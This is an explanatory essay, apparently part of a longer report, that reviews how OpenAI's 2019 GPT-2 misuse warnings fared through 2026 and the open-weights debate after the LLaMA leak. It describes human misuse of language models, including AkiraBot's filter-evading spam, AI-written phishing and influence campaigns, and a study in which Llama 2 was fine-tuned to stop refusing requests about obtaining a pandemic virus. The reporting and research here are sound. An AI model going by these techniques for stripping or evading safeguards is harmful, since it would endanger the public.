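At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. Each version then wrote text that largely matched its ideology. The team judged this by reading the samples and sorting them by vocabulary, but did not test whether the text would recruit anyone. They also found that the extra training made the text much harder for Grover's detector to catch.

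OpenAI's own detectors had mixed results. The simplest looked only at which words and pairs of words a text contained. OpenAI tested it on an equal mix of human and machine text, so guessing would score 50%. It was 88% accurate on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest model's. When GPT-2 chose only among the 40 most likely next words, a common way to make its writing more coherent, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. OpenAI then built a detector from RoBERTa, an existing language model that analyses text instead of generating it. This detector was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text.

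That accuracy depended on how the text was generated and how long it was. A detector trained on text written with the 40-word limit did no better than guessing on text written without it, though one trained on more varied samples still performed well. Accuracy passed 90% only once a text reached around 70 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that.

Even a 95% accurate detector would perform poorly on a real website, where machine text might be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from a machine and the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine and human posts. It will catch 95 machine posts but also flag 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flags will be wrong. For this sort of reason, Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely on other signals, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

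Zellers argued that researchers needed the generator to build a defence, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow such research than to slow the copying. But OpenAI's best detector was built from a different model, and it outperformed one built from a GPT-2 of equal size. It needed plenty of GPT-2's output to learn from, and OpenAI had published a large set in May. Researchers could therefore have worked on detection without the weights, though they could not have tried every way an abuser might alter the model.

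### What the monitoring found and what it missed

OpenAI looked for actual misuse on websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divide possible abusers by skill and resources, from people who are merely curious or ideologically motivated, to programmers able to build a spam tool, to well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers.

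OpenAI found people on the forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans. It found no working tools, and nobody seemed to be writing code for one. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to the press coverage in February, so its warning had probably spread the idea to some of the people it was worried about.

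Solaiman and colleagues conclude that unskilled abusers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had believed. This was an unusually early concession, since OpenAI had checked part of its own warning against evidence and published the result within nine months. Critics who want to show that the warning was exaggerated can cite OpenAI itself. However, the concession covers only how soon unskilled abusers would act, and does not address whether or when skilled ones would use such models.

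The report also acknowledges that OpenAI could not see what skilled abusers were doing. Criminal groups and governments don't plan their operations on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues call the actions of state-sponsored groups "notoriously difficult to monitor". OpenAI left that monitoring to governments and specialist companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but the report does not say which governments or for what purpose.

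So the monitoring gave good evidence about misuse by amateurs but almost none about misuse by professionals. If a state had been using GPT-2 carefully in the summer of 2019, OpenAI's search of the forums would have found no more than it did. This gap matters because the February announcement had mentioned political actors, and Howard had named a foreign power as the most likely abuser. The monitoring also covered only a short period. By November, the 774M model and a full-size copy had been public for less than three months, and OpenAI had not yet released its own 1.5B model.

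### What the nine months achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Copies did appear, as the sceptics had predicted, but somewhat later than they expected. A professor at New York University had told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. The first public copy of the full model took six months and relied on free computing from Google. Training costs later fell, and by 2024 Willison reported that a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train.

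Cameron, the senior employee in Shevlane's interviews, admitted that the spread of similar models also contributed to OpenAI's final release. Others had published larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer keep its abilities out of reach. OpenAI acknowledged those models in its November announcement, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

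OpenAI used some of the time well. The reader surveys, the sample texts and the better detector all date from those months. But Cameron recalled a colleague saying in April that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions, and four partners could not supply it quickly. The papers from Cornell and Middlebury in the November report are dated October, when anyone could already download OpenGPT-2, CTRL and the largest version of Grover. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told *MIT Technology Review* that the staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

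There is some evidence that OpenAI influenced other companies' release decisions. In January 2020 Google withheld the weights of a chatbot, citing unresolved questions of safety and bias. Microsoft did not share the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model, and Cameron told Shevlane that this was due to concern about the risks of generated text. Shevlane could not get interviews with the people involved, and companies have other reasons to keep expensive models to themselves, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced these decisions.

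The delay may have prevented some harm between February and August 2019, when nobody could download a model as good as the full GPT-2. It can't have prevented any after late August, when outsiders released OpenGPT-2, their own replication of the model. Defenders of the warning therefore cannot credit the delay for the absence of large-scale misuse in later years.

The copies do not show that the warning was false either, only that people could get the model. OpenAI's monitoring suggests that lack of access was not what held amateurs back. Solaiman and colleagues judged that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 without a person checking them. They expected this difficulty to encourage somebody to build an easy public service for generating text in bulk. They called such a service "a substantial threat" and said its timing was hard to predict. In June 2020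 OpenAI announced its own text-generating service, built on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, with rules for customers and the power to cut them off.

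## 2019 to 2026: what became of the four misuses OpenAI named

People mostly used GPT-2 for harmless things. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had listed programmers who completed code with it, a paper on correcting grammar from the writing-software company Grammarly, and several chatbots, games and poetry generators. They had also searched public forums and found discussion of misuse but no working tools. The best-documented misuses of GPT-2 are researchers' tests of whether a misuse would work.

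After OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it could see much more of how people tried to abuse a language model.

### What OpenAI saw through its API

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) and for people writing malicious software with Codex, its code-writing model. Many of the people it caught had other aims, such as writing spam for dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies with the model.

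This suggests that OpenAI's 2019 list had the wrong emphasis. It put spam last. It also included abusive content, but OpenAI had pictured somebody mass-producing abusive posts for social media, whereas a person acting out a racist fantasy with a chatbot may never show it to anyone. OpenAI did not publish how many of the hundreds fell into each group, so we can't tell from its account how rare political propaganda was.

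OpenAI at first expected abusers to generate long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier influence operations, so it capped how much text GPT-3 would produce. A pilot study showed that the cap made little difference to how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI later came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading material "could be the greater risk".

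The 2022 review covers only people who chose a service that OpenAI monitored. OpenAI checked customers' planned uses and limited how much text they could generate. A government with a propaganda department had good reason to avoid that service, and by then it could download the full GPT-2 instead.

### Misleading news articles

GPT-2 could write news stories that readers believed, as the Cornell surveys had shown, but OpenAI found nobody running a fake news site with it. Such sites multiplied after chatbots arrived. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026 and was finding 300 to 500 more each month. It counts a site if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-written text, fails to disclose this clearly, and looks to an ordinary reader like the work of human journalists.

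In April 2023 NewsGuard had found only 49 AI-generated news sites. That count isn't comparable with the 2026 one, because the method changed. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, the analysts in 2023 searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, so they could miss a site that edited those phrases out. By 2026 they were using detection software from Pangram Labs and checking its results by hand. NewsGuard also sells this data to advertisers, which gives it a financial interest in a high count. Even so, the rise from dozens to thousands is too large for the change of method alone to explain.

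Most of these sites seem to exist to earn money from advertising. One, "News 24", falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but the story carried advertisements from Expedia and AT&T. The Macedonian teenagers ran the same business in 2016, but they cut and pasted their stories instead of generating them by machine. Only 358 of the 3,006 sites, about one in eight, belong to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

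Real newspapers use AI as well. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, cite an audit that detected AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, mostly at small local outlets. Visokay and colleagues also sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

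Very little of that is misuse. A roofer who uses a chatbot to tidy up a home page adds to the total without deceiving anyone who matters to this argument. About four-fifths of the growth came from sites that few important sites link to, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The figure was 11.6% on the most central sites, including Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central.

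All of these figures depend on detectors, which sometimes label human writing as AI-written and sometimes miss AI writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites with a reputation for publishing AI text, and the detector missed about 31% of them. The estimate by Visokay and colleagues is the best of these because it corrects for both kinds of error. They estimated how often each detector raises a false alarm using pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from a language model, and how much it misses using labelled test sets.

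OpenAI was right that language models would make fake content cheaper to produce, and people have produced a great deal of it. That doesn't show whether it has changed what anyone believes.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that people could already find far more false stories than they wanted to read, and that a small minority who went looking for them did most of the reading, so a larger supply would change little. Better writing would also make little difference, because the people who want false stories are not put off by bad prose. Sceptics had raised the same objection in February 2019, and the 2023 paper supported it with research on people's reading habits. Simon and Altay reached much the same conclusion in 2025, after a year of major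 elections around the world.

Evidence from the campaigns OpenAI has exposed mostly supports them. In 2024 OpenAI reported on five influence operations that had used its models. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community or platform, to 6, for one that triggers a policy response or something like violence. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, told LAist that AI helped the operators produce more text and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the text "in front of people in a way that seems credible".

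Some operators have since found ways to do that. In early 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, probably Chinese, that had written Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) reports that news sites in Latin America published the articles, almost always under an individual's name. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) adds that some ran as sponsored content. In those cases the operators got a cheap translation from ChatGPT but reached readers through paid placement, an older method.

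The campaign closest to what OpenAI imagined in 2019 came to light in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many of them read the articles.

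Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026) that AI helped the Iranians write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an operation like theirs would have struggled much more a few years ago. Editors accepted the text, which is a harder test than a survey of people who were paid to read one story. But one of the outlets was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review.

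OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This fits badly with its 2022 view that short posts might be a greater risk than the long fake articles that were widely feared in 2019.

The Russian campaign exposed in the same report depended less on generated text. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of the published research. The operators generated some forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

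Two months earlier, OpenAI described a similar Russian effort in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Its operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI concluded that the institution they had built, with its purported experts and risk index, mattered more than the audience they had reached. They used ChatGPT only for some isolated promotional posts.

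American campaigns used AI much more openly in the midterm elections of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies less than about $62,000 in 2024, a total so small that the earlier count may well have missed a good deal of spending. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran 90% of the advertisements, and the party suffered heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most, won the Senate race in Texas.

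An election result is weak evidence about advertising. A party can lose badly and still have lost by less than it would have without its ads, and we can't know how the Texas race would have gone without the deepfakes. Campaign advertisements also differ from fake news articles, and viewers discount them. The result does rule out the strongest form of the fear, that a campaign with enough money and generated video can simply buy the outcome. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought that the real harm might lie in deeper divisions and lost trust, and they may be right, though one election cannot show it.

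The argument that distribution is the bottleneck may also be becoming outdated. In October 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers in important House races. ChatGPT drew on them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The sites' creators did not need people to visit them as long as a chatbot treated them as news, and ChatGPT has far more readers than any fake local paper.

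### Impersonation of others online

Solaiman and colleagues describe this misuse as impersonating people in email. GPT-2 would have been a poor tool for it because it could copy a general style but could not follow instructions or carry on a correspondence. OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 found no cases of it.

In February 2026 OpenAI described banning users who posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), a small group that probably worked from China also wrote emails inviting state-level American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The group also asked for advice on face-swapping software. These impostors generally claimed to belong to a kind of institution rather than pretending to be someone the target knew.

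The impersonation with the most visible result took place in Peru. NPR's account draws on reports to superiors that Russian operatives wrote with ChatGPT. In them, the operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found.

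This striking story is weak evidence for the 2019 warning, because forged letters from an education office would have worked in 1985. ChatGPT's only demonstrated role was helping the operatives report their success, and OpenAI found that they had also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Most AI impersonation that fact-checkers see uses faces and voices. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026) examined 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Politics came up in 71 of them, most often in videos that seemed to show politicians or establishment figures announcing policies that did not exist. In 2019, OpenAI's announcement had mentioned synthetic images, audio and video alongside GPT-2, and Jack Clark had said that deepfakes were further along than text. Both were right on this point,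 though GPT-2, a text model, was not relevant to this kind of impersonation.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also tried to judge harm, which few others have done. They rated 46 of the 112 items as having a real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as a financial loss, a health risk or social unrest. The other 66 had little or no such potential. In 24 of these, too few people believed the claim for it to matter, in 19 the subject was trivial, and in 17 the claim was only slightly inaccurate. In the remaining six, the people who believed the claim lacked the means or motive to act on it.

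These proportions don't apply to AI fakes in general. Fact-checkers pick claims that look worth checking, which should raise the share of harmful ones. The ratings also measure potential harm, and a video that could have helped start a riot may have had no effect. The fact-checkers were certain of AI's involvement in only 33 of the 112 items and almost certain in another 13. A critic could quote the study correctly to argue that most AI fakes are harmless, and a worried official could quote it correctly to argue that two in five of the prominent ones are dangerous.

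Nobody can yet put a total on AI impersonation from these sources or say what it has cost.

### Abusive and faked posts

Of the four misuses, this is the one most closely tied to GPT-2 itself, though still only through tests. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, built a program around GPT-2 that wrote comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid scheme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Over four days it submitted 1,001 comments to the federal government's consultation website, more than half of the 1,810 the consultation received. The website accepted them, and when Weiss asked people to tell the fake comments from real ones, they did about as well as chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

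Zelikman had predicted something like this in The Gradient months earlier, when he wrote that GPT-2 could have varied the wording of the fake comments on net neutrality. Those comments also show that a determined person had little need for GPT-2. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in that consultation were fake, and that a single college student had sent more than 7 million using simple software that made up names. No language model was involved. Weiss's method improved on such campaigns by removing the clumsiness that gave them away, but they already worked on an enormous scale.

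The second test used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day. Solaiman and colleagues describe how David Adelani and others trained it further until it wrote Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Withholding the larger models could not have prevented that. But the researchers' best detector caught 97% of cases on the Amazon reviews, so a website that looked for fakes would have had a fair chance of finding them.

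People could also learn to spot machine text, up to a point. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues in which paid online workers did no better than chance, while university students did much better after someone walked them through examples. The average reader of a consultation response or a product review has not had that training.

People ran real campaigns with later models, but most of them failed. OpenAI named one "Nine—emdash line", partly for China's disputed boundary in the South China Sea and partly for the long dashes that gave away the generated text. Its operators posted mainly on X. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI described another network from China that wrote posts in English and Chinese against building data centres in the United States. PC Gamer wrote in *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026)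 that this network achieved "basically nothing". The Iranian operators who did so well with articles also generated batches of social media comments, but OpenAI found few likes, views or replies.

This record is biased because OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches among users of its own models. Operators who are good at hiding are probably also good at seeming like real people, and OpenAI cannot see anyone who runs a downloaded model. The failures are therefore well documented, while a success might look like ordinary public opinion. Still, the operations OpenAI caught include several by well-funded states, and if AI posts moved opinion easily, at least a few of those would probably have done so.

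Likes and views are the wrong measure for abuse because, unlike propaganda, a threat sent to a councillor or a schoolgirl needs only one reader. The possible harms that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found in their sample included abuse serious enough to affect people's health or how they live. One case could have affected a particular person, and others could have affected groups such as Jews, Muslims, trans people and police officers. The Breakout Scale would give a harassment campaign against one person its lowest score, however badly it ended.

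OpenAI's reports count accounts and campaigns but don't give the share of any platform's posts that were machine-written, so even the volume of this misuse is uncertain.

### Spam and phishing

As far as OpenAI could tell, the 2019 forum talk about using GPT-2 for spam came to nothing, but later models gave spammers real help. The clearest case is AkiraBot, a program that messaged small and medium-sized websites to advertise shady search-ranking services.

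AkiraBot got past spam filters, which catch bulk mail partly by detecting repeated text. Its operators had gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write a different message for each site, and they rotated the web addresses they were advertising. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, the messages reached 80,000 sites, and the activity went unnoticed for four months. OpenAI closed the account only after the security firm SentinelOne told it about the spam. The company had every request on its own servers and still missed it, so offering a model through an API instead of publishing its weights does not ensure that the developer will notice misuse.

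Researchers at Columbia University, working with the email security company Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 about 51% of the spam Barracuda caught was AI-generated. The figure was only about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment made. Because these are shares of the total, they don't show whether spammers were sending more messages or had only stopped writing their own, and they leave out whatever the filters missed.

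Phishing is the only one of the four misuses whose effect researchers have measured in controlled trials. In 2024, Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, and colleagues published a trial in which they divided 101 participants into four groups, emailed everyone a link, and counted how many clicked.

| Who wrote the email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bulk phishing email (control) | 12% |
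| Human experts, personalised | 54% |
| AI alone, personalised | 54% |
| AI with some human editing, personalised | 56% |

The AI searched the web for information about each target and used it to write a personalised email. In 2019 OpenAI had thought a person would still need to check such messages, but five years later a model researched and wrote them on its own and did as well as the experts.

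The trial had only about 25 people in each group, so the true click rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. That is too imprecise to show that AI is exactly as good as an expert. The gap between 12% and 54% is too wide to be luck, but it reflects personalisation, which the human experts managed as well. AI's advantage is that it can do this for thousands of people at very little cost, while an expert has to spend time on each. OpenAI made this claim about cost in 2019, and the evidence for it is strongest in phishing. The trial also stopped at the click, and a victim still has to type in a password or send money before anything is stolen.

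Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns how people have used the models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported banning a group of Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing and malware. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), it described scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One group ran a "pig butchering" scam, in which the criminal befriends a victim over weeks before proposing a fake investment. It often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replying to their Facebook posts about golf.

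Better English would help scammers, because people have long learned to spot scams by their bad grammar. Victims who report losses usually can't tell who or what wrote the messages, so crime statistics give total losses but can't separate the part that AI added. Break-ins in which AI does the hacking as well as the writing are a different kind of harm with a different record.

### How the warning came out

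The critics have the better case on GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's monitoring found no substantial misuse, and the known cases were demonstrations by people who disclosed them. But Weiss's comments and Adelani's reviews both worked, which supports the narrower warning that GPT-2 could help abusers.

OpenAI didn't say when the misuses would happen, so it could not be wrong about the timing. Clark estimated that the technology would be good enough for propaganda in one or two years, which was roughly right. Readers already believed many of GPT-2's stories in 2019, and GPT-3 arrived 16 months after his estimate. If he meant that propagandists would be using the technology by February 2021, the estimate looks too early, since the five operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 came more than three years after that date.

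OpenAI predicted the kinds of misuse well, and people have since done all four things on its list with later models. The warning fares worst on what many readers took it to imply, that a flood of fake text would overwhelm public debate or swing elections. The flood came, but as far as anyone has measured, public debate was about as bad as before. The table shows what has happened with each misuse since February 2019.

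| Misuse | With GPT-2 itself | Volume by 2026 | Measured effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Reader surveys; OpenAI found no campaign | 3,006 undisclosed AI news sites | Small in most campaigns; some Iranian articles got past editors; no election shown to have turned on it | Right about the kind and the volume, not about a large effect |
| Impersonation of others online | OpenAI found no case | Many cases, no total | One case drew a politician's response; losses unknown | Right about the kind, though mostly with video and voice; the data cannot decide the scale |
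| Abusive or faked social media posts | Weiss's 1,001 comments; Adelani's fake reviews | Many campaigns, no total | Propaganda posts got little attention; nobody has measured the harm from abuse | Right about the kind; little effect shown for propaganda, undecided for abuse |
| Spam and phishing | Talk on forums | About half of spam in one 2025 estimate | Personalised AI emails matched human experts in a small trial; losses due to AI unknown | Right about the kind, the volume and the lower cost; the data cannot decide the damage |

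## 2023 to 2026: LLaMA, the warnings about open weights and what followed

OpenAI could describe so much misuse of GPT-3 and its successors because customers sent every request to OpenAI's servers. In March 2023, LLaMA, a model about as capable as GPT-3, reached people who could run it on their own machines, where no company kept a record. Several people immediately warned about what would follow, and their main worry was that nobody could monitor the users. That lack of monitoring also makes the warnings hard to check.

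### The release and the leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Even the smallest had more than four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the models as a way for researchers without much computing power to study a technology that a few rich companies controlled. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported Meta's claim that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many standard tests. The 13-billion-parameter version could run on one professional graphics processor, which people could rent for a few dollars an hour.

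Meta gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It said this was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The arrangement was looser than OpenAI's API, because approved researchers received the files themselves, and any one of them could leak the files, carelessly or deliberately.

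The access restrictions lasted a week, until somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher who could compare the leaked files with the official ones, told The Verge that they matched. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

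Meta did not deny the leak, and its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". The company sent a takedown request to the code-sharing site GitHub, and one user's copy went offline, but the torrent kept circulating. According to Fortune (2023), Meta also said it would not give up open AI research.

The leaked files were awkward to use. LLaMA continued whatever text it received, and Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation or follow instructions as ChatGPT did. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. A spammer in March 2023 would have found ChatGPT easier to use, because it opened in a browser and LLaMA could take days to set up.

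### The warnings, and the models they were about

After the leak, Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." He made this prediction without a "could" or "might", and "get ready" suggests that he expected the attempts soon.

Other people were vaguer. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who said that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still closed to most of the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, wrote that releasing more models meant "rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". Clark was talking about the growing number of public models, so LLaMA turning out to be harmless would not make his statement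 false.

The most official warning came on 6 June, when Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate technology subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms" as possible misuses. The senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA, but acknowledged that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen". They also devoted a paragraph to the benefits of open models, including scientific research and competition with the largest companies.

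The senators' best evidence was that LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. Their weakest was the statistic that pornographic deepfakes feature women "96% of the time". The headline in their own footnote makes a different claim, that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

In October 2023 the subject changed from fraud to pandemics. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested whether open weights might help somebody obtain a pandemic virus. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, and had them play terrorists who stated their intentions openly. Meta had deliberately published the weights of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. Each participant questioned Meta's own version and one that outsiders had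 trained further so that it no longer refused harmful requests.

Meta's version nearly always refused such blatant requests, so it stood in for a future model with excellent safeguards. The altered version showed what would happen to those safeguards once anyone could change the weights. It nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants who gave a view found it much more useful than Meta's version. No participant gathered everything needed to obtain the virus in one to three hours, though Gopal and colleagues judged that one came very close. The model also invented facts and references, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time.

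Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models "will" spread the ability to acquire such weapons, however good the original safeguards. They wrote that the models of 2023 "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good. They did not predict a Llama 2 pandemic, so its absence does not refute them.

| Warning | What harm? | Done by whom? | This model or successors? | How likely? | By when? |
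|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, March 2023 | Personalised spam and phishing | Not specified | LLaMA and models like it | Stated as certain | Apparently soon; no date |
| Clark, March 2023 | A "genuinely dangerous feature" | Whoever discovers it | The growing number of public models | A gamble; no figure | No date |
| U.S. Senate letter, June 2023 | Spam, fraud, malware, harassment, obscene material and other crime | Spammers, cybercriminals, other "bad actors" | LLaMA and similar open models | "Easy to imagine"; no figure | No date |
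| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | A pandemic or other mass killing | Terrorists without specialist training | Future open-weight models | Spread of the ability stated as certain; no figure for an attack | No date |

### The reply from Princeton

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, answered the first warnings within days of the leak. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they pointed out that people had for years been able to download models only slightly less capable than LLaMA, such as GPT-J. Experts had long predicted a wave of malicious use, yet Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented case except a research study.

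They doubted that malicious misuse was happening unnoticed, because people had noticed plenty of misuse that was not malicious. Students were handing in generated essays, a science fiction magazine was receiving large numbers of machine-written stories, and a university had sent its students a generated message of condolence after a shooting. But people noticed these cases because the text was clumsy or because somebody admitted using a machine. A competent phishing email gives the victim no such clue, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that crime is rare than that cheating on homework is rare.

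Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that easily generated text would not help spammers much. A spammer's difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam, and some spammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. That makes sense when a person has to handle every reply, but if a model can carry on the correspondence, the scammer has less reason to put sceptical people off. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this, and thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models for both fraud and disinformation.

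Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stands out because they said how they could turn out to be wrong. If reports of malicious use were still absent "in the next few months", they wrote, people should rethink the risk. The senators' letter, dated three months after the leak, is a convenient check because the senators had every reason to collect bad examples. They gave two: some people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate the conversations, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built from LLaMA, partly because it gave false answers. The second is not misuse, so the early evidence supported Narayanan and Kapoor on the text harms they discussed.

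### Marginal risk, step by step

The two sides were partly talking past each other. One listed things a person could do with an open model, and the other replied that people could already do those things. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for settling such disputes by measuring the marginal risk of open models against both closed models and older technology, such as web search. Its 25 authors include Narayanan and Joelle Pineau, who had spoken for Meta's AI laboratory after the leak.

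Their method has six steps, and they worked through two examples. The example below is sexual images that people make of somebody without consent.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of public figures or people they know.
2. Describe the risk that existed without open models. People had long done this with Photoshop, and by 2020 users of a single Telegram bot, which relied on simpler software, had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
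3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them. None of this stops anybody from making an image at home.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, people with no skill can use it. A closed service can refuse such requests, while users of an open model can get around its filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents with identifiable victims.
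5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so recalling them is hopeless. Websites can still remove versions that somebody has adapted for this purpose, and legislators can punish people who make or spread the images.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Better safeguards in future models would not affect the copies people already have, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms.

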